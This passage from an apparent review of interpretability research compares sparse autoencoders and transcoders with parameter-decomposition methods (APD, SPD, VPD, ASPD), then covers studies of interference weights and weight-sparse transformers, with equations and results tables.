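SAEs sometimes learn separate features rather than combinations. If k features are active at once in each of two groups, a dictionary of combinations needs k · k active entries, while a dictionary of separate features needs k + k. Combinations therefore need fewer active entries when k = 1 (1 rather than 2) but more when k = 3 (9 rather than 6). An Apollo researcher raised this kind of case himself. In both cases, the dictionary the SAE learns depends on the statistics of the data, not on the model's later layers.

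One reader blamed this on optimising for sparsity, since a researcher could in principle notice from the activations alone that the space splits into colour and shape. The Apollo researchers accepted this but asked how the researcher would then know that the model uses the split.

The last example concerns the by-products of computing a function. Take an MLP layer with ten neurons that learns to approximate x². Its output is a weighted sum of the neurons, w · a, so only the direction w in the ten-dimensional activation space affects anything downstream. Nothing in the activations marks this direction as special, although a reader pointed out that gradients do, since the gradient of w · a with respect to a is w for every input. In a network this small, w is easy to read off the weights. But suppose that 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, each of which needs ten neurons. Each neuron then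 takes part in 20 functions on average, and the functions occupy overlapping parts of the activation space. A dictionary trained on these activations could be full of directions that are related to some function and look meaningful in example texts, but that the next layer doesn't read.

A reader replied that such features would at least be active on the right inputs, and that a transcoder could recover x² from the computation downstream. An Apollo researcher thought this was probably possible, but that ordinary transcoders would struggle because they would have to combine many features.

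The same reader also argued that a dictionary is useful even if it divides concepts differently from the model. Apollo replied that plain neurons would then be just as useful, since every feature is some combination of them, and that finding the right combinations is "the whole job of a decomposition". The reader was not persuaded, but admitted to doubting whether dictionary features really are concepts people can understand, which the argument assumes.

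Another commenter said the post had no conclusive argument. Its author agreed, and pointed to the hedge in the title, "may be doomed". The examples support the narrower conclusion that researchers should use some knowledge of how the model computes when they choose features. The post lists three ways to get this knowledge: guessing the form of the computation in advance, using activations or gradients from several layers, and decomposing the weights. Cross-layer transcoders already use several layers, so the argument does not by itself favour weights over them.

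One commenter also saw a danger in relying on weights, because nobody can tell from a classifier's weights whether it is safe without knowing what its two classes are. The same weights could be safe for one problem and dangerous for another. Parameter-first researchers still depend on data in this way, since they label the pieces they find by looking at the texts on which those pieces matter, much as others label dictionary features.

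### Mechanisms as directions in parameter space

In the same month, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) published *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, which presents a method for decomposing a network's weights and a positive argument for doing so. They treat all the weights as a single vector, θ. Training builds the network's abilities by changing this vector, so they look for mechanisms among vectors of the same kind. The vector θ does everything the network does, the zero vector does nothing, and an individual mechanism should lie somewhere in between.

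Braun and colleagues give the example of the knowledge that the sky is blue. A network may store this fact in many neurons scattered over several layers, but they contend that a single direction in parameter space carries it. Changing the weights along that direction should alter the output on text that calls for the fact, while removing the direction should make no difference on any other text. Because a vector of weights can span neurons, attention heads and layers, researchers don't have to decide in advance which of these contains the mechanism.

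Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this approach assumes a network does not use all of its mechanisms on every input, or at least not all to the same degree. If it did, it would have no separable parts to find. They argue that parameter decomposition otherwise assumes less than competing methods. A transcoder is a wider network with a different architecture, and can learn computations that the original layer could not perform. A sum of parameter components, by contrast, is always a set of weights that the original architecture could have had. Parameter decomposition still needs some definition of a simple component, and that definition has changed with each version of the method.

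### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

The method of Braun and colleagues, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), writes the network's weights as a sum of components:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

It trains the components to meet three requirements. They must add up to θ, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each must be simple. The loss for the first requirement is the squared difference between θ and the sum of the components.

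For the number of components in use, APD runs the network twice on each input. After the first run it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then adds up only the k components with the highest estimates, runs the network with this sum in place of θ, and trains the selected components to reproduce the original output. (In practice it fixes the number for a batch of inputs, so some inputs can have more components than others.)

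Simplicity means involving few layers and having low *rank*. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of rank-one matrices that add up to it. Rank gives no useful gradient, so APD penalises a smooth substitute, the sum of the matrix's singular values, each raised to a power below one. The singular values are the sizes of the rank-one matrices in a singular value decomposition.

Braun and colleagues tried APD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One network was the toy model of superposition, with five features in two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and a column matters only when its feature is active, so the columns are the natural mechanisms. APD recovered their directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but the components were about 11% too short. With 40 features in ten dimensions, the similarity was 0.996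 and the components were about 6% too short. Sparse autoencoders show similar shrinkage, and here the penalty on singular values probably contributed to it.

In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons had to approximate 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each of its inputs. APD found a component for each function, even though every function involved several neurons and every neuron helped compute several functions. Braun and colleagues then switched off half the components at random. The output usually changed little as long as they kept the components for the active inputs. Some components also partly carried a second function, and removing these made the output less accurate whenever that function's input was active. When the researchers divided the neurons between two layers, APD found components that extended over both layers, but more of them mixed functions.

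Three faults made the method hard to scale to larger networks. Each component is as big as the whole network, so a thousand components for the four-layer language model's 28 million decomposed weights would take 28 billion numbers. The results also depend heavily on k, and nobody knows how many components an input should need in a realistic network. Finally, gradients don't reliably predict the effect of removing a component, because they measure only the effect of a very small change. For instance, when an attention head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change upstream hardly changes the softmax output, but removing the upstream component might.

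### Replacing estimates with random ablations

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, removed all three problems. It decomposes each matrix into rank-one *subcomponents*, which take far less memory. A later step groups these into components that may involve several matrices. SPD has no k, and instead of using gradient estimates, it removes subcomponents and checks how the output changes.

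SPD gives every subcomponent a *causal importance* g between 0 and 1 on each input. A value of 0 means the subcomponent can be partly or fully removed without affecting the output, while a value of 1 means it has to stay. A small trained network predicts g for each subcomponent from a single number, the dot product of the input activation with the direction the subcomponent reads. SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and trains the altered network to match the original's output. A penalty also pushes every g towards zero.

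If g is too low for a subcomponent the network needs, the random numbers will often be small and the output will get worse, so training raises g. If g is higher than necessary, the penalty lowers it. The penalty applies to g and not to the size of the matrices, which is why SPD largely avoids shrinkage. In the toy models of superposition, the lengths of the recovered columns were within about 1% of the true ones.

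Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey also used a toy model to test whether parameter decomposition suffers from feature splitting. They inserted a 2 × 2 identity matrix into the middle of the toy network with five features. A transcoder trained on such a linear step can keep adding features for narrower and narrower groups of inputs, and each larger dictionary will score better. Parameter decomposition requires the pieces of a matrix to add up to the original, which removes the reward for splitting it further. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for each matrix, but used five for the matrix that stores the features and two for the identity. APD failed on this network.

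Comparing the two methods also shows how uncertain the ground truth can be, even in a toy model. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, roughly one for each function, and Braun and colleagues took this as a success. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were nearly always needed together, forming a single block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey now think that APD's answer was wrong because k was badly chosen. They have good reason, since SPD's subcomponents reproduce the network's computation more cleanly, but a toy model is a weaker test if researchers revise its known answer when a better method disagrees.

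### The parts of adversarial parameter decomposition

When Bushnaq and colleagues trained SPD on language models with random ablations alone, they found that they could make the output worse than a random guess by choosing which "unimportant" subcomponents to remove. *Adversarial parameter decomposition* (abbreviated VPD because APD was already in use) therefore searches for the most harmful ablations during training. They applied this method to the four-layer language model.

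VPD starts, like SPD, with rank-one subcomponents, and allows more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. At first these do not add up to the matrix. VPD puts whatever is missing into a remainder, the *Δ-component*:

Δ = W − (u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ)

With the remainder Δ included, the parts add up to exactly W throughout training. Unlike a subcomponent, Δ can have any rank, so it could hide complicated computations. To prevent this, VPD fixes Δ's causal importance at zero, which means the network has to work with any fraction of Δ, including none.

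A single *causal importance function* predicts g for every subcomponent at every token. SPD's small networks each received only one dot product, but this function is an eight-layer transformer that receives the input activations of all 24 matrices. It can also use later tokens, which the language model cannot. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues report imply that its layers contain about 400 million weights, roughly six times as many as the model under study. The function is not part of the explanation of the model, but the explanation relies on its predictions of which subcomponents are needed, and nobody has decomposed the function.

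The importances set limits on what VPD may remove. It multiplies subcomponent c by a *mask* m_c, which it computes from the importance g_c and a free number r_c between 0 and 1:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

If g_c is 1, the mask is 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g_c is 0.95, VPD can remove at most 5% of it. If g_c is 0, the mask can have any value from 0 to 1. The network then runs with the matrix

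W′ = m₁u₁v₁ᵀ + m₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + m_C u_C v_Cᵀ + m_Δ Δ

The masks differ from token to token, and so does W′. Ideally, the output stays close to the original for every permitted choice of the numbers r. There are infinitely many choices, so VPD samples them in two ways.

*Stochastic sampling* draws each r from a uniform distribution. At every token, it also masks a random subset of the 24 matrices and leaves the others unchanged. Training then covers removing parts from one matrix, several, or all of them in a single run.

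*Adversarial sampling* uses a second optimiser, which adjusts the numbers r to make the output as bad as possible. After each step, it sets any r below 0 to 0 and any r above 1 to 1. Restarting this search for every batch of text would take too long, so VPD carries the numbers over from one batch to the next and updates them three times per batch. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues start with new numbers and use more steps.

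### The five losses

The training loss has five terms:

L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_stochastic + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_Δ

The coefficients β set the relative weight of the loss terms. L_adversarial and L_stochastic both use the KL divergence to measure how far the masked network's next-token predictions are from the original network's. The KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. Bushnaq and colleagues give both terms a coefficient of 0.5. The stochastic term keeps training from stalling early on and from giving up ordinary accuracy to improve the worst case.

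L_importance counts how many subcomponents are in use. For each subcomponent, let F_c be the sum of g_cᵖ over all the tokens in a batch. With N tokens in the batch,

L_importance = (F₁ + F₂ + …) / N

where the sum covers the subcomponents of every matrix. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. A subcomponent with g = 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum at the start and about 0.76 at the end, when a fully important one adds 1. There is then little to gain from intermediate values, and most importances end up near 0 or 1. Bushnaq and colleagues begin with p = 2 because training is easier that way.

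L_frequency deals with a gap in the idea that a rank-one matrix must be simple. Two pieces that write the same direction can merge into one:

u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ

The merged piece has rank one even if A and B do unrelated jobs. L_importance offers no reason to separate them, because a piece that is important on 32 tokens costs the same as two pieces that are important on 16 tokens each. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers in some decompositions, where a subcomponent did one thing when its dot product with the input was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative. They added a penalty that rises slightly faster than frequency:

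L_frequency = (F₁ log₂(1 + F₁) + F₂ log₂(1 + F₂) + …) / N

Without the division by N, the merged piece now has a penalty of 32 · log₂33 ≈ 161, and the two separate pieces have a total penalty of 2 · 16 · log₂17 ≈ 131. One argument for the logarithm, from information theory, is that a frequently used subcomponent needs more precise storage because its errors affect more outputs. But Bushnaq and colleagues say they chose the formula largely by trial and error.

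L_Δ is the average squared entry of the Δ-components. In principle the masks already force these components to be harmless, but the other losses never reach zero, so L_Δ is added to keep the Δ-components small.

### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose, for example, that on some input, piece A adds +3 to a number in the output and piece B adds −3. Removing both pieces leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one shifts it by 3. With masks m_A and m_B, the output changes by 3(m_A − m_B). The table gives the error for each assignment of importances, measured as squared error instead of KL divergence to keep the arithmetic simple.

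| g for A | g for B | Change in the output | Average squared error, random masks | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3(r_A − r_B) | 1.5 | 9 |
| 1 | 0 | 3(1 − r_B) | 3 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 3(r_A − 1) | 3 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row passes, so both pieces count as important, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged. The first row would have passed a test that removed all the unimportant pieces together. Random masks do reveal the error in that row, but the average error they produce is only a sixth of the worst case.

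The importance penalty now pushes training toward a better split. If A and B belong to the same matrix and always cancel, training can delete both, which removes two importances without changing the sum of the pieces. If they read different directions and cancel only on certain inputs, the network does compute two contributions on those inputs, and an explanation that left them out would be incomplete.

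The test can also be stricter than intended. Suppose that A and B are parts of one mechanism, which a researcher would only remove as a whole. A single mask m would apply to both, and the change in the output would be 3(m − m) = 0. VPD cannot use a shared mask like this during training, because it masks rank-one subcomponents separately and groups them into components only afterward. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much difference this makes in practice. They seldom needed the grouping step, because most subcomponents were understandable on their own.

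### Why every combination has to be harmless

Bushnaq and colleagues defend the strict test by describing a useless decomposition that would pass a weaker one. The decomposition has a component θ_x for every text x in the training data. Each θ_x produces the network's output for x and is declared important only on x. One more component makes the sum of all the components equal to the network's weights. This decomposition perfectly passes a test that removes all the unimportant components at once, but it is only a lookup table of the training data, which anyone could construct without examining the network.

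The table fails once the unimportant components may also stay, because adding another text's component to θ_x will in general change the output for x. By contrast, if a decomposition passes the strict test, the components needed for one text can be combined with those needed for another and still give the right output for both. Researchers could then explain a network one text at a time and combine the results into an account of the whole. Attribution graphs for single prompts are not guaranteed to combine in this way.

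But no useful decomposition could withstand every possible ablation. Suppose a network has 200 circuits that are inactive on some input. Because of superposition, half of them each add 0.01 of noise to an output and the other half each subtract 0.01, so the noise cancels. Random masks would shift the output by only about 0.04 on average. An optimiser free to choose any mask would remove only the negative half, which shifts the output by 1. By the strict test, all 200 circuits would be important, though the network hardly uses any of them.

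The remedy is to restrict the optimiser by requiring the numbers r to be the same for every text in the batch during evaluation. The optimiser then has difficulty exploiting the accidental noise of any one text, but it can still easily exploit a fault that affects many texts. Bushnaq and colleagues admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness an explanation needs. They suggest judging robustness by the ablations researchers would realistically carry out, such as removing the subcomponents that matter for biology and checking that the model still behaves normally elsewhere. This is sensible, but it makes the standard for faithfulness depend partly on what people intend to do with the explanation. In their measurements, the decomposition withstands a short adversarial search but fails under a long one.

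### What a list of subcomponents leaves open

VPD splits a model's weights into subcomponents and identifies which ones the model needs for each text. Bushnaq and colleagues build attribution graphs with these subcomponents as nodes to see how they work together. Goodfire describes two paths to the word "her" in the graph for "the princess lost her crown". One carries information about gender from "princess", and the other starts at "lost" and promotes object pronouns. The researchers have also decomposed attention layers and edited the model by changing a subcomponent by hand.

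Like graphs built from transcoders, these graphs estimate how strongly one part influenced another but do not give the function that connects the two, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that they have not yet explained the network's computation. Much of what is missing concerns the nonlinear functions, where many subcomponents can act on the same neuron at once. In their preliminary study, these interactions looked simpler than the worst case, but the study settled little.

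VPD also seeks a short description of the computation only indirectly, by looking for a short description of the weights used on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues call the description of the weights a proxy and say that they lack a general measure of how simple a subcomponent's computation is. The Apollo researchers objected to sparse autoencoders on the grounds that sparsity in the activations need not match the structure of the model. Parameter decomposition relies on sparsity too, but it counts the parts that the output depends on, which is closer to what both sides want to know.

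### Who is pursuing it

A small group has done most of this work. Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq and Dan Braun developed APD at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, with Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel. Bushnaq and Braun also did most of their work on SPD there, but by the time the SPD paper appeared, they and Sharkey were at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Oliver Clive-Griffin, also at Goodfire, joined them for VPD, as did Bart Bussmann, Nathan Hu and Michael Ivanitskiy of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, and the independent researcher Linda Linsefors. The group has published its code.

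Its members have also tried other ways to decompose a network's parameters. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), by Brianna Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, starts from the gradient of a loss that compares the network's output with a baseline output. It looks for low-rank directions in parameter space, a few of which can reconstruct this gradient for any given input. Like APD, it relies on the effects of very small changes, whereas SPD and VPD remove parts and observe the result. Bushnaq and colleagues also thank Antoine Vigouroux for related experiments. Outside the group, Matena and Raffel published a decomposition in 2025 that uses Fisher information, which measures how sensitive a network's predictions are to each of its weights.

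The approach therefore depends on far fewer people than the activation-first strategy does. Cao and colleagues, who favour a method that combines weights with activations, say that VPD's decompositions of larger models are uninterpretable. Bushnaq and colleagues expect to have to revise the method as they scale it up, but think its successors will resemble it. Researchers in the two camps do discuss their work with each other. The VPD paper thanks Chris Olah for a long correspondence about how subcomponents interact, and Joshua Batson and Emmanuel Ameisen, who worked on attribution graphs at Anthropic, for detailed technical discussion.

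## Strategies that combine the two or train models to be easier to read

Some researchers use both activations and weights. Cao and colleagues learn features and pieces of weight matrices together. A group at Anthropic starts from features, then studies which of the weights between them are useful. Researchers at OpenAI instead train a model with so few weights that people can read them directly.

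### One sparse code for features and weights

There can be many ways to split a matrix into rank-one pieces, as the identity matrix illustrates. Activation-Supported Parameter Decomposition (ASPD), which Cao and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the features in the model's activations to choose among them, so that each piece reads or writes a recognisable feature.

They define this link causally. A piece's write effect on a feature is how much the feature changes when the piece is absent, and its read effect is how much the use of the piece changes when the feature is absent. Ideally, each piece would have such links with only a few features. Training for this directly would mean testing every pair of piece and feature at every training step. For GPT-2 small, they use 24,576 features and as many pieces, which makes about 604 million pairs.

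ASPD avoids the search by giving features and pieces a shared code. As in an SAE, an encoder turns a residual-stream vector r into a sparse list s. Entry s_c is the strength of feature c, and it also acts as a switch for piece c of the weight matrix W:

r̂ = D(s)

ŷ = g₁(v₁ · x)u₁ + g₂(v₂ · x)u₂ + … , where g_c = 1 if s_c > 0 and g_c = 0 otherwise

Here D is a decoder, x is the input of the matrix, and ŷ approximates its output y = Wx. The loss is

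L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ_act ‖r − r̂‖² + λ_sparse L_sparse(s)

The first term trains the active pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix. The second makes s a good description of the activation, which ties each piece to a feature. The third keeps most entries of s at zero, though in practice the encoder does this without a penalty by keeping only the largest entries, an average of 32 per token. All three terms depend only on the matrix and nearby activations, whereas VPD learns from changes in the model's final prediction, which may be dozens of layers away. Cao and colleagues think this local signal is why ASPD works in larger models.

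They also argue that a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition. Without its offsets, a transcoder gives the output

ŷ = ReLU(v₁ · x)u₁ + ReLU(v₂ · x)u₂ + …

This is the ASPD formula with g_c = 1 whenever v_c · x > 0. ASPD becomes a transcoder when λ_act is zero, the encoder takes x as input instead of r, and the encoder's rows are the vectors v. In a transcoder, v_c therefore determines both whether a feature is active and how strongly, whereas in ASPD it determines only how much the piece writes, which can be negative.

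The argument holds for a transcoder trained on a single matrix. Transcoders usually imitate a whole MLP layer, including its nonlinear neurons, so their features are not pieces of any matrix in the model. The argument also depends on a looser definition of parameter decomposition than the one Bushnaq and colleagues use, because the ASPD loss does not force the pieces to add up to W.

For example, suppose again that the identity matrix only receives the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that ASPD has learned one feature for each. The pieces e₁e₁ᵀ and e₂e₂ᵀ then reproduce every output. But e₁e₁ᵀ could be replaced by a piece with u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 5) without increasing the loss, because the 5 only matters for (0, 1), where this piece is switched off. The two pieces would then no longer add up to the identity matrix. Deleting the new piece from the matrix would change the output for (0, 1) to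 (−5, 1), although the piece is supposedly inactive on that input. VPD would reject this split, because its masks can remove the remainder Δ while keeping the faulty piece. Real activations constrain v much more than two inputs do, but only on tokens where the feature is active.

### How ASPD compares with VPD

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models: an MLP input matrix in GPT-2 small, an MLP output matrix in Gemma-2-2B and an attention output matrix in Qwen-3-8B. They included a transcoder trained on the same matrix and a version of VPD with the reconstruction loss ‖y − ŷ‖² added.

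In their intruder test, they gave a language model four excerpts of text on which one piece is active and one excerpt from a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would score 0.20. For the editing test, they trained a separate SAE on the matrix's output, chose one of its features and deleted the pieces that affect this feature most. They then measured the chosen feature's share of the total change in the SAE's features, and divided it by the share when they deleted an equal number of random pieces instead. A ratio of 1 is no better than chance.

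| Method | Intruder, GPT-2 small | Intruder, Gemma | Intruder, Qwen | Editing ratio, GPT-2 small | Editing ratio, Gemma | Editing ratio, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder on one matrix | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| VPD with reconstruction loss | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.1 |

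On the two larger models, VPD's pieces were recognised hardly more often than chance. Many were also redundant. On Gemma, the average overlap between the tokens that activate two VPD pieces was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.03 for ASPD. When the edits targeted several features at once, ASPD's ratio on Qwen rose to 11.1, while VPD's was 0.8. The transcoder did about as well as ASPD on Qwen's intruder test and better on the Gemma edits, so the shared code cannot fully explain ASPD's lead over VPD.

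The intruder test also favours ASPD because it checks whether the texts that activate a piece have something in common, and the switch for each ASPD piece is in effect an SAE feature. Cao and colleagues therefore ran another test, in which a language model compared the texts that activate a piece with the texts that activate the output feature it affects most. On a scale from 1 to 3, ASPD's pairs scored 0.61 points higher than random pairs on Qwen and 0.30 points higher on Gemma. VPD's differences were 0.17 and −0.02. This is better evidence than the intruder test that ASPD's pieces write what their labels suggest. For attention output matrices, however, the encoder reads the residual stream after the attention layer has written to it, so the switches in the Qwen test depend partly on the output they are meant to explain.

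The editing ratios overstate how well the edits target the chosen feature. On Qwen, only 5.3% of the change from an ASPD edit fell on that feature, compared with 5.0% for the transcoder and 2.0% for VPD. ASPD's ratio is much higher than the transcoder's mainly because random edits with ASPD pieces were so unfocused. The researchers also measured changes only on tokens where the chosen feature was active, so they would have missed damage on other tokens, such as the wrong output for (0, 1) in the identity example.

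It is hard to know how well VPD would have done if its own developers had run it. Cao and colleagues trained it themselves on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed all 24 matrices of their model together. When Cao and colleagues counted a piece as active only if its causal importance exceeded 0.1, VPD's intruder score on GPT-2 small rose from 0.37 to 0.53, about the same as the transcoder's, but it reached only 0.22 on Gemma and 0.26 on Qwen. Adjusting the sparsity penalty during training didn't help either.

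More importantly, ASPD leaves out the two VPD losses meant to make a decomposition faithful. One makes the pieces add up to the matrix, and the other tests the output under ablation. When Cao and colleagues added each loss to the transcoder, its intruder score on Qwen fell from 0.60 to 0.36 with the sum loss and to 0.22 with the random-ablation loss. They took this as a reason to drop both, though they still see value in the ablation loss because it pushes the pieces to work independently. A parameter-first researcher could just as well conclude that pieces are easier to recognise when they don't have to match the weights. The comparison is good evidence that ASPD finds recognisable pieces in an eight-billion-parameter model, but it does not test whether the model would still work without the pieces ASPD treats as inactive.

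Cao and colleagues decomposed all of GPT-2 small, splitting its 72 matrices into 442,368 pieces. They scored the connection between two pieces by how strongly both are active on the same text and how well the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. In the MLP of layer 7, they found a piece of the input matrix that is active on names such as NBC, ABC and Fox. Its strongest connection is to a piece of the output matrix that is active in news contexts generally. That output piece affects later features for news, papers and tabloids. An attribution graph might show the same features, but it would not identify the weights that connect them. They also traced a well-known circuit of attention heads in this model.

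### Useful connections and interference

Such connections can be misleading, which was one reason Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for single prompts. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026), Turner, Wu and Batson of Anthropic study the problem in a one-layer transformer small enough to measure directly what individual connections do.

They describe the model by its *virtual weights*. A virtual weight is the direct effect of one unit on another, computed by multiplying the matrices between them. The units are input tokens, positions, the 4,096 features of a transcoder and the scores for the next token. For example, each of the 4,096 vocabulary entries has a virtual weight to the score of every entry, which makes about 16.8 million. All of these pass through a residual stream of 256 dimensions, and the embedding and unembedding matrices that determine them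 contain only 2.1 million numbers. Training therefore can't set each virtual weight independently, and some will be large by accident. Turner, Wu and Batson call a virtual weight *interference* if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour.

In the word ACETYLCHOLINE, for example, the model correctly predicts "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to any next token is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The model still predicts "E" because its other paths give "utions" low scores and all give "E" a fairly high one, although no single path ranks "E" first.

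To find such weights systematically, they use two measures. *Effectiveness* estimates how far a virtual weight moves the model's predictions, as a KL divergence. If the weight adds a to the score of a single token that has probability p, its effectiveness is the average over the text of

½ p(1 − p)a²

A large weight can have almost no effect if the token it favours is never plausible. For example, a weight that adds 3 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.0001 contributes about 0.00045, while one that adds 1 to the score of a token with a probability of 0.3 contributes 0.105, over 200 times as much. *Helpfulness* is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. It is negative for harmful weights and takes much more computation.

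The weight from "IN" to "utions" was harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the best weights from "IN". When Turner, Wu and Batson sorted these weights by effectiveness instead of size, "E" rose to second. But size was not always misleading. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text pointed to the bytes that begin Chinese characters and were helpful. Across the model, nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, while the middle of the range contained both helpful and harmful ones.

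Many virtual weights do very little. Removing the least effective 70% raised the loss from around 3.3 nats by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. But the full set has about 331 million virtual weights, over 100 times the original model's 2.9 million parameters. In a random sample of 7,765, 47.6% had positive helpfulness. Even if we count only those with a statistically clear effect, tens of millions remain to interpret. The researchers estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights could account for 90% of the total helpfulness. That would still be about 8 million, and the estimate ignores what happens when many weights are removed at once.

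Filtering out interference did not produce a model that people can read. Turner, Wu and Batson suspect that the choice of units is to blame, since the same model might have far fewer connections if, for example, its tokens were grouped by language or part of speech. They expect parameter decomposition to run into similar interference, because its components also communicate through the residual stream. Their measurements also cannot be turned directly into edits of the model, because each virtual weight is a product of matrices that other virtual weights share and cannot be deleted on its own from the original parameters.

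### Training a model with few weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI try to prevent superposition during training. One explanation of superposition is that a normal, dense network approximates a much larger network with few connections, so they train a network with few connections directly.

After each training step, the training method keeps the largest entries of every weight matrix and sets the others to zero. The number kept shrinks gradually, usually over the first half of training, until about one weight in a thousand is left in the sparsest models. The method also sets three quarters of the activations to zero inside the layers and where the layers read from and write to the residual stream. Most of the models have eight layers, and all are trained on Python code.

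Gao and colleagues tested whether this makes the models easier to understand using 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that still performs well when everything else in the model is frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same overall prediction error. When they removed only the circuit for a task, the model performed much worse on that task.

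The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. When the string ends, the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far, and a second head detects whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. This suggests that the model will fail on longer lists, because the extra tokens lower the average. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, the same as a single bracket in 20. When Gao and colleagues made the nested lists longer,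 the complete model, not just the circuit, began to leave out the second bracket. Predicting this new failure makes the explanation more convincing than if it only fitted known behaviour. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The researchers chose the three circuits they studied by hand because they seemed simple, and each took about a day of work. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other things. Freezing activations at their average is a fairly lenient test, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would not pass a stricter one that replaces activations with values from other texts. Turner, Wu and Batson cite a replication by Drori in which weight-sparse circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model.

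### Describing weights one at a time

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else in another. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) asked whether a single description could cover everything a weight is used for. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse models (one from OpenAI, one from Drori) and two dense models.

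Researchers set each weight to zero, one at a time, and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read these passages and wrote up to 100 short Python functions per weight, each a guess at when that weight matters. One function returns true if the current token is "import" or "from".

They scored a function by removing a weight, then restoring it on only some tokens. Suppose that removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only where the function is true brings the increase down to 0.0001, the function recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only where the function is false brings the increase down to 0.0009, the function misses 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, here 0.9, and a weight passes at 0.75 or more. A function that is true on over half of all tokens is excluded, since it could pass without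 being very informative about the weight.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that 12 to 31% of the weights in the sparse models have a single short description of this kind. Their strictest test, which requires a description to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text, gives lower figures of 15.0% for OpenAI's model and 9.6% for Drori's. The dense models scored 1.5% and 0.4%. Parameter-first researchers would expect these low scores for dense models, since they decompose matrices because individual entries are not meaningful units.

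The descriptions can reveal details that a neuron's label leaves out. For example, one neuron in OpenAI's model is active on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights, some of which matter for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers. But a description only predicts when a weight matters, not what it computes. The functions also mostly test one token or its neighbours, so they will miss weights that depend on meaning or longer context. The true share of interpretable weights could therefore be higher, but most of the nonzero weights in both sparse models still have no reliable description.

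### The cost, and a link to ordinary models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Better software could narrow this gap, but Gao and colleagues do not expect it to disappear. The fastest circuits on current chips multiply dense blocks of numbers, and when nonzero weights are scattered, most of each block is zeros. The researchers conclude that building frontier models this way will be infeasible. Making a model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but they have not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

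Nobody uses these small sparse models, and a complete explanation of one helps us understand a dense model only if both work in the same way. The failure on long lists suggests that they sometimes do, but similar mistakes can have different causes. Gao and colleagues hope that sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, would reveal common circuit patterns to look for in larger models.

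They have also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with *bridges* that translate between the two models' activations before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge resembles an SAE whose dictionary entries are the coordinates of the sparse model's residual stream. Training requires the translations to be accurate and the final predictions to stay close to the dense model's when the computation starts in one model and continues in the other. The sparse model's weights then provide candidate explanations of how the dense model gets from one set of features to the next.

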